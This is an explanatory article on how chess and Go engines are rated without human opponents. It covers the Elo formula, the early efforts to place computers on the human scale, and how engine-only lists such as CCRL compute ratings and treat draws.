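# How superhuman chess and Go engines are rated without human opponents

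## What does a rating measure, and what were humans needed for?

An engine is a program that plays chess or Go. The best engines have long been stronger than any human. They overtook humans in chess between 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match, and about 2006. In Go they did so between 2016 and 2017, with Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. Before then, people judged an engine's strength by its results against humans. Since then, engines have played almost entirely against one another, and their ratings come from those games.

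The numbers are Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, an American physics professor who began work on the system in 1959 for the United States Chess Federation. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Elo explained in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978) that the system converts rating differences into expected scores, and scores back into rating differences.

### From rating difference to expected score

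A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When two players have equal ratings, D is 0, the power of ten is 1, and E is 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, the power of ten is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. With a lead of 400 points, it is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. The weaker player's expected score is the remainder, which is 0.24 for the 200-point gap and 0.09 for the 400-point gap.

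Every 400 points of rating difference multiply the ratio between two players' expected scores by ten, and every 200 points multiply it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. So if A is rated 200 points above B, and B is rated 200 points above C, the model predicts that A will score ten points for every one that C scores, even if those two have never met. This relies on a large assumption, which Coulom states openly in *Bayesian Elo Rating*, the guide to a program for rating engines, that a single value can describe a player's strength.

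An expected score counts draws as well as wins, so it is not the same as the chance of winning. A score of 76 from 100 games might consist of 76 wins and 24 losses, or of 52 wins and 48 draws, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

Elo's own curve was slightly different from the formula above. He assumed that a player's performances are normally distributed around an average, with a standard deviation of 200 points. FIDE's current conversion table (2023) still gives 0.92 at 400 points, where the formula gives 0.91. Real results differ slightly from both curves. The computer scientist Regan notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that players rated 200 points above their opponents score somewhat under 75 per cent in practice, because the ratings themselves are uncertain.

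Running the formula backwards gives a performance rating, the rating at which a player's expected score against given opponents would equal their actual score. A player who scores 6 points from 8 games against opponents all rated 2500 has scored 75 per cent, or odds of three to one. That corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so the performance rating is 2691. When the opponents' ratings differ, one has to search for the rating at which the expected scores for each game add up to the actual total. A score of 1½ from two games, one against a 2400 player and one against a 2600 player, gives a performance rating of about 2705, whereas averaging the opponents' ratings first would give 2691.

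A perfect score doesn't correspond to any finite rating difference, because the expected score E approaches 1 but never reaches it. FIDE's table enters a notional 800 points for that case. Games against an opponent who loses every time therefore give only a lower bound on the winner's rating. The opponent has to draw at least occasionally for the games to give an estimate of the rating itself.

### Level, spread and the missing zero

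The formula uses only the difference D between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating on a list would leave every prediction unchanged. Elo described the scale as open-ended and floating, and wrote that only differences on it have real significance. He kept the existing 200-point classes and the reference point of 2000 for a strong club player because players were used to them. ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* points out that the American federation's figure of 1500 for an average club player was just as arbitrary.

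Somebody therefore has to choose an anchor by fixing one player's rating or an average rating. *Ordo* (Ballicora, 2015), a program for rating engines, sets the average of all players to 2300 by default. Users can change that average or fix a particular engine's rating at a number they choose. Coulom's program centres its ratings near zero, so many respectable engines have negative ratings.

An anchor applies only to its own rating pool, the set of players linked by games, either directly or through other players. Two players rated 2700 in separate pools may differ widely in strength, and the difference can be measured only through games between the pools. Elo illustrated the procedure with the 1972 Brazilian championship. Six of the nineteen players had FIDE ratings, averaging 2317.5. Their scores placed them about 102 points above the field's average, which was therefore 2216. From that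 figure Elo could rate the other thirteen players. One of them, Nobrega, had scored 75 per cent and received a rating of 2399. Elo thought that as few as three rated players could be enough, though not very reliably. An engine playing in Nobrega's place would have been rated on the human scale in the same way.

One anchor sets a list's overall level but not its spread, which is how far apart the list places strong and weak players. The unit is also a convention, since replacing 400 with 800 in the formula would double every gap without changing any prediction. But two programs that both use 400 can still produce different spreads. In an example from Coulom, one engine beats another 10–0. Elostat, an older rating program, places the two 600 points apart and Coulom's program places them 338 apart, a difference that adding a constant to either list can't remove. After a single win, Elostat also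 gives a gap of 600 points, while Coulom's program gives 82 because it is built on the assumption that players are close in strength and widens the gap as evidence accumulates.

Human ratings have had the same trouble, and their scale is not fixed either. According to *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes, FIDE's statistician Jeff Sonas found that ratings had been predicting results less and less well, mainly below 2000. In March 2024 FIDE changed the spread of its ratings by compressing the range 1000–2000 into 1400–2000. A rating of 1000 became 1400, a rating of 1900 became 1940, and ratings above 2000 stayed the same.

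### Two ways of computing ratings

Human federations update a player's rating by adding K × (S − E) for each game, where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K sets how fast ratings change. In FIDE's rules, K is 10 for players who have ever reached 2400, 20 for most others, and 40 for newcomers and for juniors below 2300. If a 2500 grandmaster, whose expected score is 0.24, beats a 2700 grandmaster, the winner gains 10 × 0.76, or 7.6 points, and the loser loses 7.6. A draw would have moved 2.6 points from the higher-rated player to the lower-rated one. FIDE calculates the change for each game and applies the total once a month.

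The method takes little computation and tracks players as they improve and decline, but it also lets ratings drift downward. A junior who improves takes points from opponents who have not become any worse, and players tend to leave the pool with more points than they brought into it. Elo devoted many pages to this drift and to ways of putting points back.

The alternative is to find the set of ratings that best fits all the games at once. Elo did this by hand for nine nineteenth-century masters, among them Paul Morphy and Adolf Anderssen, using 342 games from 1846 to 1862. He started everyone at 500, computed each player's performance rating, used the results as the opponents' new ratings, and repeated the process until the numbers settled. Morphy ended at 695 and Anderssen at 552. Elo wrote that adding 2000 to each rating would give an estimate on the FIDE scale. The games determined the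 143-point gap between the two men, but the 2000 had to come from outside them. FIDE's first international list was also calculated this way, before updating took over.

Modern programs do the same with more careful statistics, usually by finding the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* gives an example of what updating misses. Two newcomers, A and B, play many games against each other and none against anyone else, so their results show little about how they compare with other players. Then A meets established players and turns out to be much stronger than its initial rating suggested. B's rating ought to rise too, since B held its own against A, but an updating system leaves it unchanged, while fitting all the results together raises both ratings.

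The joint fit also suits engines because a given version of a program, on given hardware, neither learns nor ages, so its old games are as informative as its new ones. Engine rating lists generally rely on joint fits. Coulom tested several methods on human games, using 2.3 million from KGS, an online Go server. Plain Elo updating picked the winner in 55.1 per cent of games, and a joint fit that assumed constant strength did so in 55.7 per cent. Coulom found even this small advantage surprising, because many of the players were beginners who improved a great deal during the period.

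### The human scale

*Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis on a self-taught chess engine, estimates that a beginner who knows the rules would have about 1000 points on FIDE's scale and a serious low-level tournament player about 1800. Players use "master" for ratings of 2200 and above. The International Master title requires 2400 and the grandmaster title 2500, and both have further conditions. Lai estimated that a grandmaster's rating put a player in the top 0.68 per cent of officially rated tournament players in 2015. The highest official rating any human has reached is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen held on the May 2014 list, according to FIDE's *Magnus Carlsen*. Carlsen was still first in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026).

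Engines now have ratings above 3600. If a 3600-rated engine and Carlsen at his peak belonged to one rating pool, the 718-point gap would give Carlsen an expected 1.6 points from 100 games. That prediction is hard to justify because they belong to separate pools, and Lai judged in 2015 that engines and FIDE-rated humans had played too few games against each other to relate the two scales accurately.

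Go has an older measure of strength, a system of ranks. Amateurs progress through the kyu grades, which count down to 1, and then through the dan grades, which count up. A difference of one amateur rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player has on the board before normal play begins. Professionals have a separate dan scale with much smaller steps.

### Opponents and annotators

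Humans did two jobs in rating engines. As opponents, they tied engine ratings to a familiar scale, like the six rated players in Brazil. People knew roughly what a 2400 player could do, so a 2400 rating had some meaning for an engine that scored evenly against such players. Humans of different strengths could also check the spread of the ratings, by showing whether the engine's scores against weak and strong opponents differed as the formula predicts.

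Strong players have always annotated games, marking some moves as brilliant and others as mistakes, and they did the same for machines' games. Elo considered whether such judgements could be used to measure play. He wrote that a panel of experts might score every move on an arbitrary scale and arrive at a crude total, as judges do in boxing and gymnastics. He based his system on results instead, because nobody can objectively measure the quality of play in a single game.

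An opponent needs to score only occasionally, but an annotator needs to understand a move about as well as the player who made it, or else to have help. When opponents become too weak, they lose every game, and this is visible in the crosstable. An annotator who no longer understands the moves can keep praising and criticizing them, and the commentary may contain no sign of the problem.

Ranking engines against each other requires neither job, because the rules of the game determine who won. A simple program can detect checkmate, stalemate, a position occurring for the third time, or fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and it doesn't have to judge the quality of play. In Go, once both sides have passed, counting under rules agreed beforehand gives the result. As Regan notes, every chess position is in principle a win, a draw or a loss with best play. For nearly all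 positions nobody knows which, but scoring a game doesn't require knowing. If one engine takes 60 points from 100 games against another, the formula gives it a lead of about 70 rating points, whether or not a grandmaster could explain the moves.

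## How were chess computers placed on the human scale, and why did that stop?

The designers of early chess machines wanted to know how their programs compared with human players, but they had few games to judge by. Programs first beat club players in the 1960s, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet when the program Chess 4.7 scored only 1½ points against him in six games. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, and Cray Blitz, which ran on a supercomputer, earned the first ratings above 2200 in the early 1980s. In 1988 HiTech, built by Hans Berliner's group at Carnegie Mellon University, passed 2400. Deep Thought, built by a separate group there around Feng-hsiung Hsu, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen that year and later earned a rating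 of 2552.

Regan estimates that over 40 years, humans and computers played only in the low hundreds of notable games at tournament speed, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The United States chess federation calls a rating provisional if it rests on 25 games or fewer, so a rating based on those dozen games would still have been provisional.

### Forecasts from self-play

Designers could run as many games as they had time for through self-play, meaning games between versions or settings of the same program. In the late 1970s Thompson ran twenty-game matches between Belle and a copy that searched one ply (one side's move) deeper. According to Regan, each extra ply added about 200 rating points at these single-digit depths. The deeper copy therefore scored about 15 points out of 20. Six such steps would add 1,200 points, roughly the difference between a beginner and a master.

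To turn this into a forecast, a designer needed a human rating for one version of the machine and an estimate of how fast hardware would improve. At 200 points per ply, a machine rated 2200 would need three more plies to reach 2800, a rating no human had then achieved. Each ply multiplied the work by about 5.5, so the machine would have to be about 170 times as fast.

This assumes that the gain per ply stays the same at greater depths. In a further experiment, Condon and Thompson found that the gain shrank beyond depth seven, but matches of 20 games could hardly settle the question. A player with a true lead of 200 rating points will usually score between 12 and 18 out of 20, and a score of 12 alone would suggest a lead of 70 rating points, while 18 would suggest 382. Heinz, at MIT, later repeated the experiment with Fritz 6, a commercial program, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The 17,150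 games, played in matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each, showed diminishing returns with 95 per cent confidence.

Estimates of how many rating points a program gains from faster hardware have also fallen. In 1995 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) put the gain from doubling speed at about 70 points. The blog post *the new chess world champion* (2014) gives 50 points as the accepted figure ten years earlier and about 30 as the figure in 2014. These estimates come from different programs and methods, so the comparison is rough.

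Two 1990 papers, both co-authored by Murray Campbell, drew opposite conclusions about how strong chess programs would become. Berliner and colleagues ran extensive self-play experiments and warned that projections had repeatedly overestimated the actual gains. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a program of world championship strength in the foreseeable future. Hsu and colleagues projected that Deep Thought's successor would reach a rating of 3400 with a basic search of 14 or 15 plies, extended beyond 30 plies in critical lines.

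Regan judges that Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, fell between the two forecasts. It beat the world champion only seven years later, which is hard to reconcile with Berliner's pessimism. But Berliner's group had forecast what search would achieve with knowledge held fixed, and Deep Blue's designers had also improved how it evaluated positions, so the forecast was never properly tested.

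Hsu's figure seems to come from extending the rule of 200 points per ply. A 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec put Deep Thought II near 2700 at 11 plies. Starting from there, the rule gives 3100 at 13 plies, 3300 at 14 and 3500 at 15. Moravec placed Deep Blue at 13 plies but put its rating at only 2700 to 2750. Komodo 8 was close to 3300 on several engine lists in 2014, and engines have since passed 3400, but ratings from engine pools can't confirm a forecast made on the human scale.

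### The Swedish list

The most sustained attempt to keep computers on the human scale was the rating list that SSDF, a group of Swedish hobbyists, began in 1984. Its members tested programs at home on their own computers, at 40 moves in two hours, and had run more than 40,000 games by the end of 1994. One tester usually ran three games at once on six computers.

In its 1995 answers to common questions, SSDF said it had entered computers in serious tournaments, played several hundred games against humans, and used the results to set the level of its whole rating list. Regan's count of notable encounters presumably leaves out most of these games. SSDF firmly believed that a computer that played enough games against Swedish players would end up with a rating close to the one on the list.

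SSDF rated chess computers on the Swedish human scale. In 1995 it thought that American ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones, but a 1999 copy of the same text gives the difference as 50.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* article records the corrections that followed. Every one of them was downward:

| Year | Cut to the list |
|---|---|
| 1985 | 49 points |
| 1985 (next cut) | 23 points |
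| 1986 | 17–22 points |
| 1987 | about 3 points |
| 1988 | about 18 points |
| 1989 | about 70 points |
| 2000 | 100 points |

The stated reason for every cut in the 1980s was to match human ratings. The cuts add up to about 180 points in five years, so the list kept rating computers higher than their results against people justified. This may be partly because people learned how to play against computers. One rule of thumb from the period was that a new machine would perform about 100 points below its real strength against someone who regularly played computers.

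SSDF lowered its ratings in 2000 because the top programs were rated too high compared with humans. By then the list was only weakly tied to human ratings. SSDF had written in 1995 that meaningful games against people were getting harder to arrange as programs improved. It was somewhat reassured by the annual Aegon tournament in the Netherlands, where people played computers and the results agreed fairly well with the list.

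Programmers and enthusiasts argued over the ratings on the Computer Chess Club, an online forum. Laight (1999), in *Re: Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?*, noted that only 11 humans had a FIDE rating above the 2696 that SSDF gave to the program Chess Tiger. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, replied that SSDF's ratings were perfectly valid but had nothing to do with FIDE's. If monkeys played only other monkeys, he wrote, some of them could easily have ratings over 2800. Laight answered by quoting SSDF's account of its games against humans. Moreland (1999), in *Re: Conversion chart for chess ratings*, agreed more with Hyatt, arguing that programs and people had played too few tournament games against each other to convert between the scales, and that none of SSDF's top programs had a real FIDE or American rating.

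*More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data* (Koroljow, 2000) analysed 168 games that programs had played on fairly modern hardware against humans with an average FIDE rating of 2419. The programs won 78, drew 60 and lost 30, scoring 64.3 per cent. Koroljow calculated game by game that a single program rated 2542 would have made that score. The 95 per cent interval ran from 2504 to 2579, or up to 2595 if the programs differed widely in strength.

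That is well below 2696, but the two figures describe different things. Koroljow's games involved 30 combinations of program and hardware, with fewer than six games for each, and many of these combinations were weaker than the leaders on SSDF's list. Koroljow had also cautioned, in *Quantitative Implications of Chris Carsons' data* (2000), that the result was most useful if conditions stayed the same, and that grandmasters might be learning how to play against computers.

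### Level or spread?

Some forum members wanted SSDF to subtract 200 points from every rating. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, objected that by human standards the top programs were rated too high and the bottom ones too low. On this view, the main problem was that games between computers exaggerate the differences between them, and the overall level of the ratings mattered less.

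Tomic's explanation was that programs all have the same strengths and weaknesses. They excel at short-range tactics and have well-tuned openings, but they are poor at strategy. If two programs play in the same way and one calculates a little further, it has an advantage in nearly every position where the difference matters, and the other has no separate strengths that could win some games back. Humans differ in more ways, so an improvement in one respect counts for less. In Tomic's illustration, which uses random walks, two steps in the same direction along a line end two units from the start, but the average distance is only 1.80 units if each step may go along either of two axes, and 1.71 with three axes.

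The same reasoning applies to Thompson's experiment, where the two players differed only in search depth. If Tomic was right, an extra ply that gained 200 points in self-play would have gained fewer against people.

Tomic suggested recomputing the list after replacing the 400 in the rating formula with a smaller number, perhaps 200 to 300, chosen to fit results against humans at both ends of the list. With 250, for example, a program that scores 76 per cent against another would be rated 125 points higher instead of 200. SSDF's cut that August lowered all the ratings by the same amount, so the gaps between programs stayed the same. If Tomic's account was correct, the cut made the ratings of the top programs more accurate and those of the weakest less accurate.

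The random walks are only an analogy, and Tomic offered no measurements. Three years later, the statistician Jeff Sonas published results consistent with the analogy in *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003). The strongest computers scored worse than expected against humans rated more than 100 points below them, and the shortfall grew with the gap. They scored better than expected against humans rated above 2600, increasingly so as the opponents got stronger. Their scores therefore depended less on the opponent's rating than the formula predicts.

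A program's position on the human scale evidently depended on which humans it played. In Argentina, the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in a grandmaster tournament with an average rating of 2445, for a performance rating of about 2740. It then made the same score in a tournament where the average was 120 points lower, for a performance rating of 2620. Two tournaments are a small sample, however, and Sonas was still researching the question.

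Meanwhile, ratings on the list rose again. ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) shows Deep Fritz 7 in first place that January with a rating of 2754, on a list based on 90,268 games. Within months Shredder 7.04 had reached 2810, according to ChessBase's *the first che program to break 2800*. Sonas, who gave games against humans twice the weight of games against computers, put Shredder at 2700 to 2720 that August.

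### The last even matches

Matches against the best players offered a more direct comparison. The table gives the engine's score in the main matches, as Regan lists them, and its rating lead over its human opponents, calculated from that score with the Elo formula.

| Year | Engine | Opponent | Engine's score | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 2/6 | −120 |
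| 1997 | Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov | 3½/6 | +58 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4/8 | 0 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Garry Kasparov | 3/6 | 0 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Garry Kasparov | 2/4 | 0 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Michael Adams | 5½/6 | +417 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Vladimir Kramnik | 4/6 | +120 |
| 2009 | Pocket Fritz | Mercosur tournament field | 9½/10 | +512 |

The 1997 match was the most famous of these, and Kasparov came away suspecting that humans had helped the machine. The match was a weak measurement of Deep Blue's strength. Its two wins, one loss and three draws are compatible, by a rough calculation, with a true strength anywhere from 150 points below Kasparov's to more than 300 above it. Matches over the next six years were level. By then, commercial programs on ordinary computers had replaced special-purpose machines, so these opponents were much easier to obtain than Deep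 Blue had been.

Engines then quickly became stronger than their human opponents. They scored 8½ out of 12 against human players at Bilbao in 2004 and 8 out of 12 there in 2005. Hydra, which ran on specialised hardware, won five games and drew one against Adams, one of the world's leading grandmasters. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, then world champion, without losing a game. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 at a tournament in Argentina.

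The estimate for Hydra depends entirely on that one draw. If Adams had lost that game too, the score would have been 6–0, and the formula would have given no figure.

Money was also an obstacle. Laight estimated in 1999 that another tournament like Aegon would cost about $120,000, and doubted that anyone would sponsor it because IBM had already taken most of the publicity from humans playing computers.

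### What a 10–0 score measures

Suppose an engine is 800 points stronger than its human opponent. The human's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10²), or 1/101, so 100 games should bring the human about one point, most likely as two draws. Most matches are far shorter than that. If the human's points come only from draws, the chance of drawing any one game is about 2 per cent, and the chance of drawing none in ten is 0.98 multiplied by itself ten times, or 82 per cent. The same calculation for other gaps gives these figures:

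| Rating gap | Human's expected points in 100 games | Chance of a 10–0 result |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9.1 | 13% |
| 600 | 3.1 | 53% |
| 800 | 1.0 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 94% |
| 1,200 | 0.1 | 98% |

A 10–0 result is the most likely outcome of a ten-game match when the rating gap is 600 points or more. It is good evidence against a gap of 200 points, but it barely distinguishes 800 from 1,200 because it is almost equally likely at both. It also sets no upper limit on the gap, so any figure assigned to a 10–0 score, such as FIDE's notional 800 points, is a convention rather than an estimate from the games.

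Playing more games improves the estimate only slowly. In 600 games at an 800-point gap, the human would expect about 12 draws, but chance could easily make it 5 or 19, which correspond to gaps of about 950 and 720 points. Between equal players, just 25 games measure the difference more precisely, to within about 100 points either way, if half of them are drawn. Humans and computers have played fewer than 600 notable games at tournament speed.

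The formula is least reliable when ratings are this far apart. If the engine scored one point less in 100 games, perhaps because it crashed in a won position, the estimated gap would fall from 800 rating points to about 676. Sonas remarked that the mathematics already gets unclear when one player is favoured by 300 points, and SSDF called matches between computers more than 400 points apart meaningless.

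Human federations have the same difficulty with their own players. FIDE used to treat any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so a 2700 grandmaster who beat a 2000 amateur gained 0.8 of a point for an almost certain win. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* reports that FIDE now uses the true difference for players rated 2650 or more. Emil Sutovsky, FIDE's chief executive, said the change would end the "farming" of points from weak opponents.

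Giving the human a head start, such as an extra piece, can bring the scores closer again, but then someone has to work out how much the head start is worth. The Swedish list continued with games between computers. By May 2023 it covered 162,991 games by 435 computers (*The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05*, 2023).

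## How do engine-only rating lists work?

Two larger volunteer projects, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), began in 2005, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Each publishes several lists, one for each time control (the thinking time each side has) or chess variant.

CCRL depends on very few people. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) names six active testers, who play the games on their own computers. Kirill Kryukov wrote the scripts that turn the games into lists, and Sam Roelants, who develops an engine, hosts the results.

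### From a new version to a rating

Reckless 0.9.0, a version of an open-source chess engine, appears on several of these lists. CCRL generally tests only stable, publicly available engine versions and treats each one as a separate player.

The testers' computers differ in speed, so testers adjust the clocks to match a reference machine, an Intel i7-4770K processor running at 3.5 GHz. On the slower of CCRL's two main lists, engines get the equivalent on that processor of either 15 minutes for every 40 moves or 15 minutes for the whole game plus ten seconds a move. The blitz list uses two minutes plus one second a move. In January 2020, the blitz list began switching to this from 40 moves in two minutes, according to Ferdy in *CCRL Blitz conditions*.

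To find the equivalent time on another machine, a tester measures how fast it runs Stockfish 10, an old version of a leading engine. The testing conditions that CCRL published in 2007 show the arithmetic, using the benchmark of that time, a program called Crafty. If the benchmark took s seconds, the tester allowed T minutes for 40 moves, where

T = 40 × s / 48

A machine that needed 48 seconds therefore played 40 moves in 40 minutes, and one that needed 55 seconds got 46 minutes. By the same rule, a Pentium 4 that took 68 seconds would get 57 minutes, and the group's fastest machine, which took 28 seconds, would get 23. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, a tester reported that the same test ran at 40 moves in 15 minutes on a colleague's fast i7 and 40 moves in 32 minutes on an older processor. CCRL later renamed its 40/40 list 40/15 because newer hardware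 did the same work in less time.

The conversion is exact only for the benchmark program, Stockfish 10. Most strong engines now evaluate positions with neural networks, whose speed depends heavily on particular processor instructions, so two machines that run Stockfish 10 equally fast may run Reckless at different speeds. CCRL also does not adjust for engines that use several processors. The benchmark uses one processor, and any gain from using more counts toward the engine's rating, so CCRL lists Stockfish on eight processors separately from Stockfish on one.

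Next, the tester chooses an opening book, a stored set of starting moves. Any general book is allowed if it stops within 12 moves a side and isn't tuned to a particular engine. All engines in a match or tournament use the same book. The tester switches off each engine's own book and excludes any engine whose book can't be switched off. CCRL also forbids learning from earlier games. These rules separate an engine's play from its authors' opening preparation, which would affect the results of a tournament that let engines use their own books.

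One user objected that different testers used different books. Kryukov replied that a single book is easy for one tester but soon becomes an issue in a large team, where everyone has preferences. (Other groups choose their books specifically to avoid draws.)

Engines on both lists may use tablebases, which are computed tables that give the true result of every position with few pieces. The limit is four or five pieces on the slower list and six on the blitz list. Engines may not search during the opponent's turn, and the engines in a match normally get the same amount of memory for storing positions they have already searched.

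Testers choose which engines to pair, but should avoid pairing engines whose estimated ratings differ by more than 400 points. They normally run 30 games per pairing, or 60 if the pairing is interesting, so that no single pairing has too much influence. The format can be a match, a tournament or a gauntlet, in which one engine plays a series of opponents. Games usually end under the rules of chess or by resignation. Some testers also let the software declare a draw when both engines have evaluated the position as nearly equal for a set number of moves. This saves time, but Kryukov opposes it.

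After each batch of games, CCRL recalculates all the ratings together. On 16 May 2026 the blitz database held 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs. Those programs could form about 3.9 million pairs, so most pairs have never played each other. Because of the 400-point guideline, an engine rated 2400 and one rated 3792 are normally compared only through a chain of at least three engines between them, and the calculation adds up the rating differences along the chain.

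### The standings

CCRL (2026) gave these leaders on the blitz list of 16 May, counting only the best version of each engine:

| Place | Engine | Processors | Rating | Score | Draws | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stockfish 17.1 | 8 | 3792 ± 10 | 62.2% | 74.8% | 3,086 |
| 2 | Torch v4 | 8 | 3785 ± 14 | 59.2% | 79.5% | 1,210 |
| 3 | Obsidian 16.0 | 8 | 3778 ± 13 | 58.4% | 80.2% | 1,679 |
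| 4 | PlentyChess 6.0.2 | 8 | 3775 ± 13 | 58.0% | 82.0% | 1,716 |
| 5–6 | Berserk 20250606 | 8 | 3766 ± 14 | 56.1% | 83.7% | 1,208 |
| 5–6 | Reckless 0.9.0 | 1 | 3766 ± 13 | 54.8% | 89.9% | 1,590 |

Reckless shared fifth place running on one processor. Its opponents were rated about 28 points lower on average, and it drew nine games in ten. Across the whole database, White won 31.7 per cent of games, Black won 22.4 per cent, and 45.9 per cent were draws.

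By September the testers were starting on Stockfish 19. Banks's update from that month also covers Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces. Reckless 0.9.0 led that list with a rating of 4101, ahead of Stockfish 18 with 4093. On the list for Chess324, a variant that keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares, Stockfish 18 led with 3829 and Reckless had 3822.

### BayesElo, Ordo and the value of a draw

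CCRL calculates its ratings with Coulom's program, BayesElo. The ordinary Elo formula predicts only an average score, but BayesElo needs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. It gets them by adding two numbers to the model. One is the advantage of moving first, a, and the other is the draw parameter, d, which sets how often equal players are expected to draw. If White is rated W and Black is rated B, then

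P(White wins) = f(B − W − a + d)

P(Black wins) = f(W − B + a + d)

P(draw) = 1 − P(White wins) − P(Black wins)

where f(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(x/400)).

Each side's chance of winning is what the Elo formula would give if that side were rated d points lower, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. By default, the first-move advantage, a, is about 33 points and d is about 97. Coulom obtained both values from 29,610 games in amateur engine tournaments. The first-move advantage has hardly changed since then, as White's overall score of 54.6 per cent on the 2026 blitz list corresponds to 32 points.

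The draw parameter is another matter. For two equal engines with no first-move advantage, W − B and a are both zero, so each engine wins with probability f(d):

- With d = 97, f(d) is 1/(1 + 1.75), or about 0.364. Each engine wins 36.4 per cent of the games, and about 27 per cent are draws.
- With d = 194, f(d) is 1/(1 + 3.05), or about 0.247. Each engine wins 24.7 per cent, and about 51 per cent are draws.

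The second value comes from CCRL's own games. In January 2024 the tester Gabor Szots used BayesElo to estimate the parameter from the complete 40/15 database and got 194. Modern Times (2024), in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, ran the same games through Ordo and got a draw rate of 49.6 per cent between equal opponents, which was consistent with BayesElo's estimate of how common draws were. CCRL had been using the default and changed its settings that year, as it had in 2012.

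Ordo uses a simpler rule, which counts a draw as half a point and looks for ratings at which every engine's expected total equals its actual total. In *Ordo release (rating software, ELO-like)*, Coulom pointed out that without draws, this is the same as finding the ratings that make the results most probable. The version of Ordo he was discussing had no prior (BayesElo's starting assumption that players are close in strength), and he expected problems with players who win all their games.

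The prior has little effect after a thousand games, but the treatment of draws still matters. From BayesElo's formulas it follows that

P(draw) = (10^(2d/400) − 1) × P(White wins) × P(Black wins)

For a given d, the first factor is the same in every game, so it doesn't affect which ratings fit best. The remaining factor is the probability of a win multiplied by the probability of a loss. In BayesElo, a draw therefore affects the ratings exactly as a win and a loss together would, while in Ordo it has the effect of half a win and half a loss. Draws pull two ratings together in both programs, but more strongly in BayesElo.

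In 2012, Uri Blass, a forum member, asked how a better result could mean a smaller rating difference in CCRL's Chess960 results. Chiron had beaten Deep Sjeng by 64.5 to 35.5, and CCRL's figures implied a rating difference of 103 points. Critter had beaten Stockfish by more, 65.5 to 34.5, but the implied difference was only 96. Adam Hair, who had been recalculating the lists, answered in *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)* (2012) that the second match had more draws.

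The counts confirm this. Chiron had 50 wins, 29 draws and 21 losses. If each draw counts as a win and a loss, that makes 79 wins to 50 losses, a ratio of 1.58. Critter had 44 wins, 43 draws and 13 losses, which makes 87 wins to 56 losses, a ratio of 1.55. The plain Elo formula, which counts a draw as half a point, gives 104 points for Chiron's match and 111 for Critter's.

The effect can be large. In *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, Larry Kaufman (2021), a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, considered a case where one engine scores 76 per cent against another over a huge number of games. Ordo would put the engines 200 points apart whatever the mix of wins, draws and losses. Another forum member ran BayesElo on 10,000 games with 52 per cent wins and 48 per cent draws, which also make a 76 per cent score, and it put the engines 160 points apart.

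BayesElo can multiply all its rating differences by a constant, but Kaufman objected that no single constant would fix this. Weak engines draw much less than strong ones, so a multiplier large enough for the top of the list would exaggerate the differences at the bottom. A single draw parameter has the same limitation, because the draw rate it predicts depends only on the difference between two ratings. On the blitz list, draw rates also depend heavily on how high the ratings are. Each engine in the table below faced opponents whose average rating was within two points of its own. The last column gives the draw parameter that would produce its draw rate between equal players, ignoring the first-move advantage.

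| Engine | Rating | Draws | Draw parameter needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ufim 8.02 | 2536 | 25.2% | 89 |
| Hakkapeliitta TCEC v2 | 3046 | 33.5% | 121 |
| Mantissa 3.7.2 | 3316 | 56.0% | 220 |
| Viridithas 19.0.1 | 3742 | 86.8% | 460 |

The default of 97 suits engines rated around 2500 to 2700, and 194 suits those somewhat below 3300, but neither value is close to right for the top engines. One proposal in the 2024 discussion was to increase the parameter linearly with the average rating of the two players. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) also models the chance of a draw as dependent on the players' strength.

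### What the error bars cover

The "± 13" after Reckless's rating is a 95 per cent interval. It allows for luck in a limited number of games, assuming BayesElo's model is correct. Four times as many games would roughly halve the interval. Banks warns that ratings often fluctuate a lot early in testing, and CCRL prints engines with fewer than 300 games in lighter type.

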